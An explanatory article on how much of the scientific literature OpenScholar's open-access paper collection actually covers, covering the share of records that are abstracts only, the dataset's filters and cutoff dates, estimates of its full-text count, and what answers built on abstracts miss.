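# Coverage limits of OpenScholar's open-access paper collection

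## What OpenScholar is and why it searches open-access papers

OpenScholar is an open-source AI system that answers scientific questions from published papers. It searches a stored set of about 45 million papers for passages relevant to a user's question, and a language model (the kind of program behind chatbots) writes an answer that cites those passages. This design is called retrieval-augmented generation. OpenScholar's citations are supposed to lead back to text it has just retrieved, whereas a chatbot that works from memory can cite papers that do not exist.

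Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit in Seattle, built OpenScholar with colleagues at Meta and four other universities. They released a preprint and a public demo in November 2024, and *Nature* published the paper on 4 February 2026.

The name OpenScholar has referred to more than one thing. In a librarian's notice of the launch, *Research Tools (Prototype)*, Price (2024) noted that the first demo searched only computer science papers, just over a million of them. Ai2 has since built other tools on the same work. *Now in Nature* (Ai2, 2026) mentions DR Tulu, a follow-up that searches in several steps, and the report generator in Ai2's research assistant, Asta. Anyone who receives a review "made with OpenScholar" should therefore ask which version produced it and when.

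### From question to answer

The preprint *OpenScholar* (Asai, He and colleagues, 2024) describes how the system finds relevant passages. The software cuts the text of each paper into 250-word passages and converts each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. It converts the question in the same way and takes the 100 nearest passages. It also runs two live searches for more candidates, one that fetches abstracts from Semantic Scholar, Ai2's index of scientific papers, and one that covers academic websites. A second model then scores each candidate against the question. The score also takes citation counts into account, and each paper can contribute at most three passages.

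The language model receives the best-scoring passages, writes a draft, and then writes up to three comments on it. If a comment points to missing content, the software searches again and the model revises the draft. A final pass adds citations to any claims that still lack them.

In their tests on questions that need several papers, Asai and colleagues gave the model ten passages, with at most three from any one paper. A first draft could therefore draw on only four to ten papers, regardless of the collection's size. Follow-up searches can add more papers, but they do not make the coverage exhaustive.

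OpenScholar can work with different language models. Its developers ran it with both a small model they had trained and OpenAI's GPT-4o. A stronger model may write a better answer from the same passages, but it adds no papers to the collection. It may also cite papers from memory, as Asai (2024) acknowledges in the launch announcement, *Scientific literature synthesis with retrieval-augmented language models*. Papers cited this way may not exist, and the demo shows these citations without links.

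### The kinds of open access

OpenScholar's makers describe its 45 million papers as open access, a term with a strict sense and a loose one. The strict sense comes from the Budapest Open Access Initiative's *Read the Declaration*, which sixteen people signed in February 2002. They wanted anyone to be able to read papers online, copy them, distribute them and "pass them as data to software". In the accompanying *Frequently Asked Questions* (2002), the initiative rejected embargoes, periods of months or years when some publishers keep a paper closed before opening it.

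The loose sense is simply free to read online, and it is now the common one. OpenAlex's *Open access*, a help page of a large free catalogue of research, applies it to any work whose full text a person can read at some web address without paying or logging in. About 121 million of the catalogue's 322 million works qualify, or 37%. The rest are closed, which for a journal article usually means paywalled. Librarians sort the free works by colour:

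| Kind | Where the free copy sits | Licence to reuse it | Example | Works in OpenAlex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | In a journal that makes all its articles free | Normally yes | An article in *PLOS ONE* | 32 million |
| Hybrid | In a subscription journal that frees single articles | Yes | The OpenScholar paper in *Nature* | 9 million |
| Green | In a repository, while the journal charges for its own version | Any licence or none | A physics article with a free copy on the preprint server arXiv | 66 million |
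| Bronze | On the publisher's site, in a subscription journal | No open licence | An article that Elsevier frees under its own "user license", which forbids redistribution | 14 million |

The gold row includes 17 million works in journals that charge neither readers nor authors, which OpenAlex lists separately as diamond. The OpenScholar article is a hybrid case because *Nature* sells subscriptions, but Nature Asia's Japanese press release (2026) labels the article open access.

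Green and bronze open access matter most for a stored collection. According to Unpaywall, a database of free copies, a bronze article may become free only after a delay, and the publisher can later withdraw free access. Whether a collection holds such an article can therefore depend on when the texts were gathered. A green copy may be a preprint, so the passage OpenScholar retrieves may differ from the published version.

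### Three properties that "open" runs together

People often call a paper "open" if it is free to read, licensed for reuse, or available in a form that software can process. A paper can have one of these properties without the others.

Anyone can read the articles in PubMed Central, the US National Library of Medicine's free archive of biomedical papers. But only some of them are available for text mining and other reuse, according to the archive's guide to bulk downloads, *PMC Article Datasets*. Millions of articles are in an "Open Access Subset" under Creative Commons or similar licences, some of which rule out commercial use. Another set contains hundreds of thousands of author manuscripts, the accepted versions that funders require researchers to deposit. These manuscripts are machine-readable, but many have no open licence. By default, software may mine them, while other uses must stay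 within the fair-use limits of copyright law.

A paper can also be free to read but inaccessible to programs. SSRN, a large repository of papers, requires visitors to solve puzzles or open an account after a few downloads, and OpenAlex leaves SSRN out of its count partly for that reason. These steps block programs that gather texts by the million, though a patient person can still get the paper. Old articles are also hard for programs to use when the free copy is a scanned image without machine-readable text.

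A licence to reuse is what free papers most often lack. About 80 million of the 121 million free works in OpenAlex are green or bronze, and a work can be in either category without such a licence.

OpenScholar needs machine-readable text to search a paper. OpenScholar's developers need permission to redistribute that text if they want to publish the collection, as they have done. Readers of its reviews need a free copy or a subscription to check what a cited paper reports.

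### Why the collection leaves paywalled papers out

Before making a choice about paywalls, the OpenScholar team decided to search papers instead of the open web. Lead author Akari Asai recalls in the University of Washington's *In a study, AI model OpenScholar synthesizes scientific research and cites sources* (2026) that an early version, which used Google search data, might cite papers of little relevance, only one paper, or a random blog post.

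The second choice was to store open-access papers only. Asai wrote in the announcement that the team wanted to respect all applicable licences and copyrights. The preprint likewise says that OpenScholar uses no "license-protected papers" when it answers, and it leaves the proper handling of copyrighted text to future work. The restriction also suits the decision to release everything, because Ai2 offers the collection for download, and including paywalled articles would have meant distributing publishers' text.

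The stated reason, respect for licences, suggests the strict sense of open access, which would exclude bronze articles. But the announcement does not define the term, so finding out which papers are included would require inspecting the 45 million records.

In its November 2024 announcement, Ai2 warned that the restriction "can significantly degrade our ability to answer questions" in fields where closed papers are more common. It did not name the fields or quantify the loss. It suggested using paywalled papers while linking to the publisher and limiting verbatim copying. When the *Nature* paper came out, *Science* listed the missing paywalled literature among its caveats, according to *Open-source AI for science*, a note from WING NUS, a research group at the National University of Singapore.

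### Coverage, recall and selection bias

Bramer, Giustini and Kramer (2016) studied medical databases in *Comparing the coverage, recall, and precision of searches for 120 systematic reviews*. They distinguished coverage, the share of the relevant papers that a database holds, from recall, the share that a particular search finds.

Suppose exactly ten trials have tested whether a breathing exercise improves sleep. Six report an improvement and four report none. A collection holds seven of the ten, and a search of it returns five.

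- Coverage is 7/10, or 70%. An abstract counts as holding the paper, so coverage would still be 70% if two of the seven were abstracts only.
- Recall is 5/10, or 50%. The collection lacks three trials, and the search overlooked two that were there.

If the collection contains 7 of 10 relevant papers and the search finds 5 of those 7, recall is 7/10 × 5/7 = 5/10, or 50%. A better search could raise recall to at most 70%, unless OpenScholar also uses its live lookups to find papers outside the collection.

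Readers can't tell from coverage and recall whether the answer is wrong. If the search finds three trials with an improvement and two without, the reader sees the same 60% success rate as in the full set. The review is incomplete but does not mislead on this point. But if the three trials missing from the collection all reported no improvement, and the search returned five of the six successful ones, the evidence would look unanimous, even though coverage would still be 70% and recall 50%.

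In a single review, the omissions could be due to chance. They cause selection bias if the included papers differ systematically from the omitted ones, for example because trials with disappointing results are more often behind paywalls. Whether the papers differ systematically is an empirical question that can't be settled with a coverage figure.

Real reviewers also don't have a complete list of the relevant papers. Bramer and colleagues approximated one with the papers included in 120 finished reviews. This method is sensible, but it omits any paper that every reviewer missed.

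### How complete a review has to be

Someone who is new to a subject and wants its main ideas can tolerate low recall. Well-established findings appear in many papers, so missing any one paper usually matters little, and a newcomer who keeps reading will probably find it later. An answer built on ten good passages may be enough for this purpose. It cannot support a claim such as "no study has examined this", because the study may exist outside the collection.

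In *Chapter I* of the Cochrane Handbook, the standard manual for reviews of health evidence, Cumpston, Flemyng and colleagues describe a systematic review as an attempt to gather all the evidence that meets criteria fixed beforehand, using explicit methods documented in a protocol. Such reviews often combine the studies' results into one estimate, so each missing study can change it. Arber, Wood and Miller, in *Search strategy development*, therefore advise searching as extensively as possible. PRINTEGER's *Searches for evidence*, a guide to systematic searching, warns that a limited search may cause selection bias by turning up an unrepresentative set of studies. It recommends searching several databases, including specialist and regional ones.

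Some of the necessary evidence is not in papers. Cochrane, which publishes the Handbook, requires its reviewers to search clinical trial registers where relevant, partly to reduce publication bias, the distortion that arises when studies with striking results are more likely to be published. OpenScholar's collection consists of papers, so a trial that appears only in a register would be missing from it even if every paper were free to read.

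A systematic review must also be repeatable. OpenScholar has one advantage over a commercial search engine here, because its collection is a fixed file that anyone can download and search again. The writing step is less repeatable, because Asai and colleagues ran the language model at a setting that adds some randomness to its output. The same model generates the follow-up search queries, so two runs on one question can end with different papers. Asai and colleagues do not claim that such systems can fully automate the synthesis of scientific literature.

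## What the 45 million records contain

OpenScholar's developers built the collection by splitting the text of peS2o, a dataset that Ai2 had prepared for training language models, into passages. A model learns from clean prose and probably learns about as much if a few million awkward papers are left out, but a reviewer may need one of those papers.

*peS2o (Pretraining Efficiently on S2ORC)* (Soldaini and Lo, 2023), the dataset's public documentation, lists the filters used to build its first two versions and gives the number of records that passed. Readers can use this list to trace a paper from Semantic Scholar and see whether OpenScholar can find it.

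### Two routes into peS2o

The records in peS2o come from two datasets that Ai2 derives from Semantic Scholar. The full-text records come from S2ORC, which holds the body text of open-access papers in English and, according to Ai2, contains more than 10 million documents. The abstract-only records come from S2AG (Semantic Scholar Academic Graph), which covers over 200 million papers, with titles and, for many of them, abstracts.

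The number of full texts available depends on when the dataset is copied. According to Ai2's project page, *S2ORC*, a single release in July 2020 increased the number from 8 million to 12 million. Ai2 has rebuilt the dataset continuously since January 2023, so each version of peS2o is a snapshot of it.

For the full-text records, Soldaini and Lo used Grobid, an open-source program that converts papers into structured text. They kept the section headings and paragraphs that Grobid identified. They removed figures, tables, reference lists and anything else that was not running text.

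A "full-text" record therefore contains less than the complete paper a library would hold. Clinical trial papers often report side effects or subgroup results in a table and mention only the main ones in the prose. If a number appears only in the table, no passage contains it, so OpenScholar cannot retrieve it from the collection even though the paper counts as a full-text record. The stored text also lacks reference lists, so reviewers cannot use it to trace older studies through the references of newer ones, as they often do.

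### What the filters remove

Soldaini and Lo applied separate tests to the two kinds of record:

| Test | Full-text record | Abstract-only record |
|---|---|---|
| Language | English is the commonest language among the paragraphs | English abstract; the title is in English or consists of reasonably common words |
| Date | Published after 1969 | Published after 1969 |
| Length | At least 500 words and five paragraphs | Abstract of 50 to 1,000 words |
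| Completeness | Has a title and an abstract | Has a title and an abstract |
| Legibility | The most frequent word consists of letters and makes up less than 7.5% of the text | The words are not extremely rare on average; from version 2, few signs of scanning errors |

The language test excludes research written in languages other than English, though perhaps not all of it. A Spanish article with an English abstract would fail as a full text, but its abstract might qualify for the other set. Soldaini and Lo do not say whether they considered the abstracts of rejected full texts. The test is also imperfect. Version 3 includes an abstract from a 2021 telecommunications conference that starts in Serbian and then repeats the content in English.

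The date test excludes papers from before 1970 because they often reach Semantic Scholar through optical character recognition, in which software reads letters off a scanned page, and Soldaini and Lo considered the resulting errors unrecoverable. The test also excludes clean texts from those years. For example, Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA is too old for the collection, so OpenScholar can find information about it there only in later publications. The exclusion matters little in a fast-moving field but more in one whose scholars still work from older publications.

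The length and completeness tests exclude many letters, editorials and short case reports, which often have no abstract or fewer than 500 words. Some are included anyway because Semantic Scholar has filled the abstract field with the opening of the text. Version 3 includes a 2003 letter about treating hepatitis C in patients with thalassaemia, a blood disorder, whose "abstract" appears to be most or all of the letter. It also includes part of a poem from the journal *Neurology*.

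The legibility tests are meant to remove garbled text, but they may also remove some sound papers. The most frequent word in English prose is usually "the", at around 6% of all words, not far below the 7.5% limit. Soldaini and Lo also cut individual sections in which the average word is extremely rare on the web. This might remove sections that consist mostly of chemical names or gene symbols, although they don't report how many.

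They do give totals. From 11.3 million full texts they kept 8.24 million, or 73%. The abstracts fared much worse. The S2AG source contained 91.1 million papers in January 2023, and version 1 of peS2o kept 59.4 million of them. Version 2 kept only 30.6 million. (These counts leave out about 161,000 records in each of the first two versions, which Soldaini and Lo set aside for testing language models.)

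The only change Soldaini and Lo describe between the two versions is a further test for scanning errors. It looks for words split by stray spaces, such as "A b stra ct", and rejects an abstract with more than four such breaks. They applied it only to abstracts from sources likely to contain scanned text. If nothing else changed, this test removed 28.8 million abstracts, nearly half of the total. Some of these were probably readable, and Soldaini and Lo do not report checking a sample. A paper can therefore be absent from the collection for reasons unrelated to a paywall.

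The documentation has no equivalent list for version 3. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester, Raffel and colleagues, 2025), whose training dataset reuses version 3, describes the same kinds of filter in general terms. They remove papers that are too short, are not in English, have incorrect metadata or contain scanning errors. The thresholds may have changed.

### Cut-off dates

The 45 million figure comes from version 3 of peS2o, which Kandpal and colleagues say covers papers from 1 January 1970 to 6 October 2024. Versions 1 and 2 end on 3 January 2023. A review written with version 3 in December 2026 cannot draw on papers from the previous 26 months unless one of OpenScholar's live searches finds them.

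Asai and colleagues ran their main tests of OpenScholar on version 2 of the data, because they had built their questions and models before version 3 existed. The published scores therefore reflect a collection of about 39 million records that stopped at the start of 2023.

The team released both collections for download, and anyone running OpenScholar on their own machine can install either one. Soldaini and Lo's documentation for Ai2's *peS2o* still lists version 2 as the latest, although the file listing also has a version 3 folder. Anyone judging a review needs to know which version the reviewer used, because the two differ by 21 months of research and about six million records.

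### Most of the records are abstracts

The counts for version 2 show how far "papers" is from "full texts":

| Version 2 | Records | Share of records | Words | Share of words | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-text | 8.24 million | 21% | 36.1 billion | 86% | 4,380 words |
| Abstract-only | 30.57 million | 79% | 5.9 billion | 14% | 194 words |

About one record in five includes the body of a paper. These records make up most of the text, because an average paper is more than twenty times as long as an average abstract. The share of records is the better guide to whether OpenScholar can use the body of a particular paper, while the share of text is closer to what it searches, because a long paper yields many passages and so has more chances to match a question.

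The usual descriptions of the collection obscure this split. Asai and colleagues describe peS2o as open-access papers from S2ORC and leave out S2AG, which supplied most of the records. They also write that their test questions require searching an "open-access collection of full text of papers". Soldaini and Lo open their documentation with "~40M creative open-access academic papers", although a table further down the same page lists 8.24 million full texts. When *Nature* published the OpenScholar paper, Ai2 again wrote of 45 million open-access papers. The stated totals are correct, but a reader who takes the descriptions literally will expect about four times as many full texts as the collection probably has.

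### Whether the abstracts include paywalled papers

The evidence suggests that some of the abstract-only records come from papers that are not open access. If they all came from open-access papers, the phrase "45 million open-access papers" would still be accurate, though generous, since some records contain only an abstract.

Soldaini and Lo give a detailed list of their tests for abstracts, including one for the pattern of spaces between letters, but none for open access. They describe the source as titles and abstracts of papers in Semantic Scholar, which indexes both paywalled and free journals. Publishers commonly show abstracts to everyone, so Ai2 could have collected them without access to the paywalled papers.

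Individual records in version 3 fit this reading. One is the abstract of a 2001 article on virus infections in a neonatal unit, published in a Wiley journal. Another comes from a 2004 conference paper on links between computer chips, published by the engineering society IEEE. Both publishers sell access to much of their older work. However, the authors may have posted free copies, so these two examples alone are not enough to confirm the reading.

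The collection almost certainly contains abstracts of paywalled papers, though how many is unknown because Ai2 has not published a breakdown by access status. Ai2 may have removed paywalled papers at an earlier stage without documenting it, and the words "open-access" in the dataset's description are some reason to consider this. But that would have been the most consequential filter, and it would be odd to omit it from such a detailed list of filters.

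However, an abstract-only record does not prove that a paper is paywalled. Version 3 also has only an abstract for a 2022 article on wearable posture sensors in *Electronics*, an MDPI journal that makes every article free. Ai2's software may have failed to obtain or convert the file, or the converted text may have failed one of the tests. Readers who find that OpenScholar relied on an abstract may therefore still be able to find the full paper for free.

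### An estimate for version 3

Soldaini and Lo's documentation does not give separate counts of full texts and abstracts for version 3, but the number of passages can be used to estimate the split. Asai and colleagues report 45 million papers and 234 million passages, an average of 5.2 passages per paper. At 250 words a passage, the average record has at most 1,300 words, compared with 4,380 for the average full text in version 2. Most of the 45 million records must therefore be far shorter than a complete paper.

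A more precise figure needs the number of passages in each kind of record. A text of 4,380 words fills seventeen and a half blocks of 250 words. Since the last block of a paper is usually incomplete, the average is about 18 passages. An abstract of 194 words fits into one. If *F* is the number of full texts in millions, then:

18*F* + (45 − *F*) = 234

17*F* = 189

*F* ≈ 11.1

On this estimate, version 3 has roughly 11 million full texts and 34 million abstracts, so full texts make up about 25% of the records, a little more than in version 2.

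The calculation assumes that papers in version 3 are as long as those in version 2, that nearly all abstracts fit into one passage, and that the developers indexed the abstract-only records. It also depends on the passage count, on which the sources disagree. Asai and colleagues give 237 million in their introduction and 234 million in their methods description. Turner (2026), a data scientist who summarized the *Nature* paper, gives 236 million, and Ai2 rounded the number to about 250 million at the launch. These differences hardly affect the result, since even 250 million passages would imply only 12 million full texts.

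The length of the papers matters more. Kandpal and colleagues extracted 6.3 million full texts from version 3, with 35.7 billion words between them. That is about 5,670 words per paper, or 23 passages instead of 18. Longer papers use up the 234 million passages faster, and the estimate falls:

| Assumption about version 3 | Full texts | Share of 45 million |
|---|---|---|
| Every full text has 18 passages, as in version 2 | 11.1 million | 25% |
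| Every full text has 23 passages, as in the papers that Kandpal and colleagues extracted | 8.6 million | 19% |
| Those 6.3 million papers have 23 passages each and all other full texts have 18 | 9.3 million | 21% |
| Every full text has 18 passages, and the developers did not index abstract-only records | 13.0 million | 29% |

The third row is based on the most information, but also on the assumption that the extracted papers have the same text in both datasets. Nine to eleven million seems the most plausible range.

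Asai and colleagues write that they split "the main text of each paper" into blocks. An abstract-only record contains only a title and abstract, so they probably split that text into blocks too. If they skipped those records instead, a search of the collection would miss about 32 million of the advertised 45 million papers, and OpenScholar could find them only through its live lookups.

Every record in peS2o is labeled as full text or abstract, and the files are public, so anyone with enough disk space could count the labels and replace the table's estimates with two exact numbers. Checking the last row would also require looking up some abstract-only records in OpenScholar's own index.

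### Free to read and licensed for reuse

The developers did not specify in their announcement which sense of "open access" the collection follows. The 6.3 million papers also help answer that question. Kandpal and colleagues were building the Common Pile, a set of training texts that anyone may lawfully reuse, so they could not use version 3 unfiltered. They kept only the full texts that were in the public domain or under one of three Creative Commons licences. CC BY requires users to credit the author, CC BY-SA also requires them to share adaptations on the same terms, and CC0 waives the author's rights as far as the law allows.

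EleutherAI, the nonprofit research group that led the project, explains in its announcement, also titled *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), that a work counted as "open" only if anyone had permission to use, study, modify and redistribute it for any purpose. Works whose licences forbid commercial use or adaptations fail that standard, as do bronze articles, which have no open licence.

The Common Pile's 6.3 million full texts are 57% of version 3's total if version 3 has 11.1 million, and 73% if it has 8.6 million. OpenScholar would therefore have between 2.3 and 4.8 million full texts that fail the Common Pile's licence test. Version 2's count is further evidence that such texts exist, since it already had 8.24 million full texts. Unless Ai2 discarded many of those when it made version 3, about two million or more must have failed the test.

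Some of these papers presumably have the more restrictive Creative Commons licences, which still permit a good deal of reuse. For others, Ai2 has no licence on file. For example, the version 3 record of a 2020 article on dies for bending sheet metal has an empty licence field. An empty field may reflect poor metadata rather than a missing licence. EleutherAI found it "surprisingly hard" to identify the licence of a given work and judged the automatic tools too unreliable. Kandpal and colleagues relied on Semantic Scholar's licence data for papers, so they may have missed some openly licensed papers and included some that were mislabelled.

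Despite that uncertainty, the full texts in the collection seem to be open access in the loose sense, not the strict one. So when Asai and colleagues write that OpenScholar uses no "license-protected papers", they probably mean that they took no full texts from behind paywalls, since they cannot mean that every stored text has an open licence.

Ai2 distributes peS2o under ODC-By, a licence for databases. The licence covers the compilation but does not change the copyright in each paper, so downloading the collection gives no new right to republish its articles.

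A paper's licence makes little immediate difference to someone checking a review, but it could affect later versions of the collection. Publishers have a stronger case for demanding the removal of papers that have no open licence, and if Ai2 complied, the next version could have fewer full texts from the same years.

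## How a paywalled paper can reach an answer, and what its abstract leaves out

OpenScholar does not use full texts from behind paywalls, but it can still cite a paywalled paper, normally from its abstract. The paper then appears in the references like any other, although the language model received perhaps 200 words of it.

### From the question to ten passages

OpenScholar collects candidate passages from three sources, the first of which is its stored collection. Asai and colleagues attached each paper's title to each of its 250-word passages, so a passage from the middle of a methods section still carries some sign of its topic. The software takes the 100 passages nearest to the question. A paywalled paper can be among them only as an abstract, and only if the collection holds a record of it.

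The second source is a live search of Semantic Scholar. Its search engine works poorly with long questions, so the language model first turns the question into keywords. For each keyword, OpenScholar adds the abstracts of the ten most-cited matching papers to the candidates. A broad keyword such as "insomnia" matches thousands of papers, and the ten most cited will mostly be old and famous. A recent paywalled trial is included only if a keyword is narrow enough that fewer than ten matching papers have more citations. According to Webster (2026), in *Scholarly AI Search Shortcomings and the Need for Better Metadata*, Semantic Scholar also draws on some full texts under agreements with publishers, but OpenScholar takes only abstracts from this search. Ai2 later offered OpenScholar's own full-text passages through the same service. These passages come from the open-access collection, so they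 add no paywalled text.

The third source is the commercial search engine You.com, limited to academic sites such as arXiv and PubMed, the US index of biomedical papers. OpenScholar submits the original question and takes the top ten results. It adds the full text of open-access papers to the candidates, but only the abstracts of other papers. This search can therefore supply the full text of an open-access paper that the collection lacks or holds only as an abstract.

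In their tests, Asai and colleagues limited the papers from the two live searches to ten, so most candidates probably came from the collection.

The pool can grow to a thousand passages. The scoring model, called the reranker, then processes each passage together with the question. This is slower but more precise than the first search, which converts the two into numbers separately. The system uses the reranker's scores and citation counts to choose ten passages for the language model, with at most three from any one paper.

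When Asai and colleagues removed the reranker from the GPT-4o version of OpenScholar, its correctness score on computer science questions fell from 57.7 to 52.4. Its citation score, which measures whether citations support the claims they are attached to, fell from 39.5 to 22.9.

The reranker may also work better for some questions than others. Asai and colleagues trained it on questions that a language model wrote from abstracts. These questions are mostly about a paper's main topic, so the training included fewer questions about doses or dropouts.

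Follow-up searches use the same three sources. They can find a paywalled paper that the first search missed, but they can retrieve only its abstract.

| Step | What OpenScholar collects | What a paywalled paper can contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Search of the collection | The 100 nearest passages | Its abstract, if the collection holds it |
| Semantic Scholar search | Abstracts of the ten most-cited papers for each keyword | Its abstract, if Semantic Scholar can supply it |
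| Web search | Ten results from academic sites, with the full text where it is free | Its abstract |
| Reranking | The ten best passages, at most three per paper | Usually one passage |
| Follow-up searches | More passages from the same three sources | Its abstract again |

The findings of a paywalled paper can also reach an answer second-hand. An open-access review may describe a paywalled trial, and OpenScholar can retrieve that description and cite the review. This works best for well-known results, which many later papers repeat. But the user gets someone else's summary of the trial and may not learn which trial it was, because the stored texts have no reference lists and a passage may identify the trial only as "[14]".

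### Eighteen passages against one

An average full text in version 2 of the data fills about 18 passages, and an average abstract fills one.

Suppose every passage on a subject has a 5% chance of being among the 100 nearest to a question. A paper with only an abstract then has a 5% chance of being found. A paper with 18 passages is missed only if none of them is among the 100, so its chance of being found is 1 − 0.95¹⁸, or 60%. If the chance per passage is 1%, the chances of finding the two papers fall to 1% and 17%.

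In practice, a paper's passages are not equally likely to be used in an answer. Most of its 18 passages have little to do with any given question, whereas its abstract covers the main topic in one passage. If the question is about the paper's main finding, the abstract may be the best passage, and the paywall then matters little. But to answer a question about a detail, OpenScholar needs the one passage that contains it, which it does not have if the paper is paywalled.

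The limit of three passages per paper narrows the gap between full texts and abstracts in the final selection. A full text with eighteen passages can fill at most three of the ten places, but OpenScholar can choose the three that best fit the question.

The same averages give a rough idea of how often OpenScholar retrieves abstracts. Version 2 has about 148 million passages from full texts and 31 million abstracts. If abstracts matched questions as often as full-text passages do, about 17 of the 100 nearest passages would be abstracts, some of them from open-access papers.

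### A question that the abstract does not answer

Suppose one of the ten imaginary sleep trials from the earlier example is paywalled. According to its abstract, 120 adults with insomnia either practised a breathing exercise or read a book before bed, and the breathing group fell asleep eleven minutes faster. Only the results section reports that nine of the 60 people in the breathing group stopped because of dizziness, and that participants over 65 did not improve.

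A user asks whether breathing exercises for insomnia cause dizziness.

1. OpenScholar searches the collection. An open-access trial with similar results would have a passage on side effects that matches the question closely. The paywalled trial has only its abstract, which matches "breathing exercises" and "insomnia" but not "dizziness". With so few trials on the subject, it may still be among the 100 nearest passages.
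2. The live searches may find the trial again, but they return the same abstract.
3. The reranker gives the abstract a low score because it does not mention dizziness, and the ten places probably go to other passages.
4. The language model notes that its draft has little on side effects and searches again. The new query leads to the same abstract.

The nine people who stopped therefore do not appear in the answer, unless the authors of some open-access paper happened to mention them.

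If few other passages are relevant, the abstract may still get one of the ten places. The language model then receives an abstract that reports a clear benefit and doesn't mention side effects. It should conclude nothing about dizziness from this, but it might write that the trial found no side effects. OpenScholar's final check might catch that claim, because the abstract doesn't support it, but the check can't supply the missing number.

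Suppose the user asks whether the exercise helps people over 65. The abstract refers to "adults", so the model may count the trial as evidence in favour, even though its older participants did not improve. Checking the citation against the abstract would not reveal the error, so the user would have to read the paper itself.

### What abstracts leave out

*A comprehensive and quantitative comparison of text-mining in 15 million full-text articles* (Westergaard, Stærfeldt and colleagues, 2018) is the largest comparison of the facts computers can extract from abstracts and from full papers. Most of the papers came from Elsevier and Springer through a Danish university library's collection. The researchers had both the full text and a separate abstract for 10.4 million papers.

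Westergaard and colleagues used software to look for names of genes, proteins, diseases and parts of the cell. It gave a pair of names a higher score if they often occurred together in the same sentence, paragraph or document. The researchers then checked the scores against databases of known links. The results in the table are the probability that a true link scored higher than a false one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

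| Kind of link | Full texts | Abstracts of the same papers | Full texts, sentences and paragraphs only | Abstracts, sentences and paragraphs only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disease and gene | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Protein and protein | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Protein and part of the cell | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.64 |

Full texts did better than abstracts on all three kinds of link, but Westergaard and colleagues write that the improvements "were not overwhelming". At a low rate of false positives, which matters more in practice, full texts did better only on links between diseases and genes.

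In the last two columns, the software ignored pairs that occurred in the same document but in different paragraphs, and the advantage of full texts shrank or disappeared. OpenScholar also works with short blocks of text and passes on at most three per paper, so it may miss some of what a full text offers even when it has one.

These results probably understate what a reviewer loses. Westergaard and colleagues point out that database compilers are more likely to record a link if it appears in an abstract, which favours abstracts in the test. The software also pooled millions of papers, so a link missing from one abstract could turn up in another. Pooling suits someone who wants established facts, but a reviewer who needs a particular trial's findings cannot get them from the abstract of a different trial.

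*Large-Scale Event Extraction from Literature with Multi-Level Gene Normalization* (2013) measured how many of the "events" in an article's body also appear in abstracts. An event is a statement that something happens to a gene or protein, such as one protein binding to another. Only 7% of the events that software found in the body of an article also appeared in that article's own abstract. Including every available abstract raised the figure to 37%, so other papers' abstracts make up for only part of what an article's own abstract leaves out.

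Many events in a paper's body are background from earlier research or minor steps in an experiment, and some are software errors, so the 7% does not mean that abstracts omit 93% of a paper's findings. Length also explains much of the figure. The same study found 43 events per 100 sentences in abstracts and 25 in full texts. An average full text in version 2 of OpenScholar's data is about 23 times as long as an average abstract, so at those rates it would have about 13 times as many events. Even if every event in an abstract came from the body, the abstract could then cover only about 8% of the body's events.

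Westergaard and colleagues cite an earlier study of 3,800 articles about the roundworm *C. elegans*, in which adding the full text raised recall from 45% to 95%, a much larger gain than in their own test. The difference is plausible if papers in a narrow field repeat one another less than papers in biomedicine as a whole do.

#### Which details go missing

*Towards classifying species in systems biology papers using text mining* (2011) cites work by Tanabe showing that abstracts rarely mention laboratory kits, primers and chemical reagents, while methods sections are full of them. A collection that has only the abstracts of most papers is therefore poorly suited to questions such as "which studies used this antibody?"

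Cohen, Johnson and colleagues (2010), in *The structural and content aspects of abstracts versus bodies of full text*, found much more material in parentheses in the bodies of articles than in abstracts. Scientists often put sample sizes, error margins and test statistics in parentheses, so abstracts probably leave out some of what a reviewer needs to judge how strong a result is. Abstracts also tend to omit limitations. Westergaard and colleagues write that abstracts present only the most important findings, while authors discuss limitations and concerns at the end of the full text. OpenScholar may therefore report a paywalled study's main result without the authors' reservations.

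Webster cites a study by Guowei Li and colleagues, who found that abstracts often leave out important features of the research and can misstate its findings. If OpenScholar relies on an abstract that misstates a finding, its citation check won't catch the error, because the retrieved text supports it.

For a medical reviewer, the most important omissions are likely to be harms, null results and differences between subgroups. The text-mining studies counted genes, proteins and reagents, so they give only a rough idea of how often abstracts omit these findings. An average abstract of 194 words is too short to report all the results of a trial with one main outcome, six secondary outcomes, three subgroups and a list of side effects, so the authors have to choose which to include. If they choose the most striking results, an answer based on abstracts will be both incomplete and biased toward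 those results.

The software in these comparisons matched names and sentence patterns. A current language model can infer much more from an abstract, for instance that a "double-blind" trial had a control group, but not the number of dropouts if the abstract omits it.

#### Where an abstract is enough

An abstract is usually enough to identify what a paper is about. *Is searching full text more effective than searching abstracts?* (2009) describes an attempt to improve a US National Library of Medicine tool that suggests subject headings for papers. The tool's developers gave it full texts instead of abstracts and, after much tuning, got a modest gain that was probably not worth the effort.

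Webster quotes Jimmy Lin's finding, from experiments on biomedical articles, that searching paragraph-sized pieces of full texts "consistently outperforms abstract-only search". OpenScholar searches this way, but only for papers whose full text it holds. Its abstracts of paywalled papers are therefore more useful for identifying papers to obtain than for learning their results.

### Abstracts that are faulty

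The text OpenAlex stores as an abstract is sometimes not an abstract. Kim, Holst and Ginis (2026), in *One in Eight OpenAlex Abstracts Has Integrity Issues*, examined 10,000 randomly chosen English-language journal articles that had an abstract listed in OpenAlex and at least one citation. Two people and two AI systems judged the first 1,000 abstracts, the two people settled the disagreements, and an AI model then applied the resulting rules to all 10,000. It rejected 1,205 (12%).

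The largest group, 353 records, had too little content. Some held only the conclusion of a longer abstract. In one of these, 17% of patients had a recurrence, but the disease and the treatment are missing from the text. Other records contained citation details, the paper's introduction or a website's menu. Another 139 broke off mid-sentence, many of them after exactly 200 characters.

The rejection rate depends on how strict the judge is. Before they discussed their disagreements, one of the two human judges rejected 7% of the first 1,000 abstracts and the other rejected 23%. The decline over time is clearer. The AI model rejected 21% of abstracts from before 2000 and 6% of those from 2020 onwards.

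Semantic Scholar gathers its abstracts separately from OpenAlex, so its error rate may differ. If it has similar errors, peS2o's filters should remove some of them. The filters for versions 1 and 2 required at least 50 words, and a text of 200 characters has about 30. But if a paper has no full-text record, removing its bad abstract removes the paper from the collection. The filters would not catch an introduction in place of an abstract, since it is ordinary prose of a suitable length.

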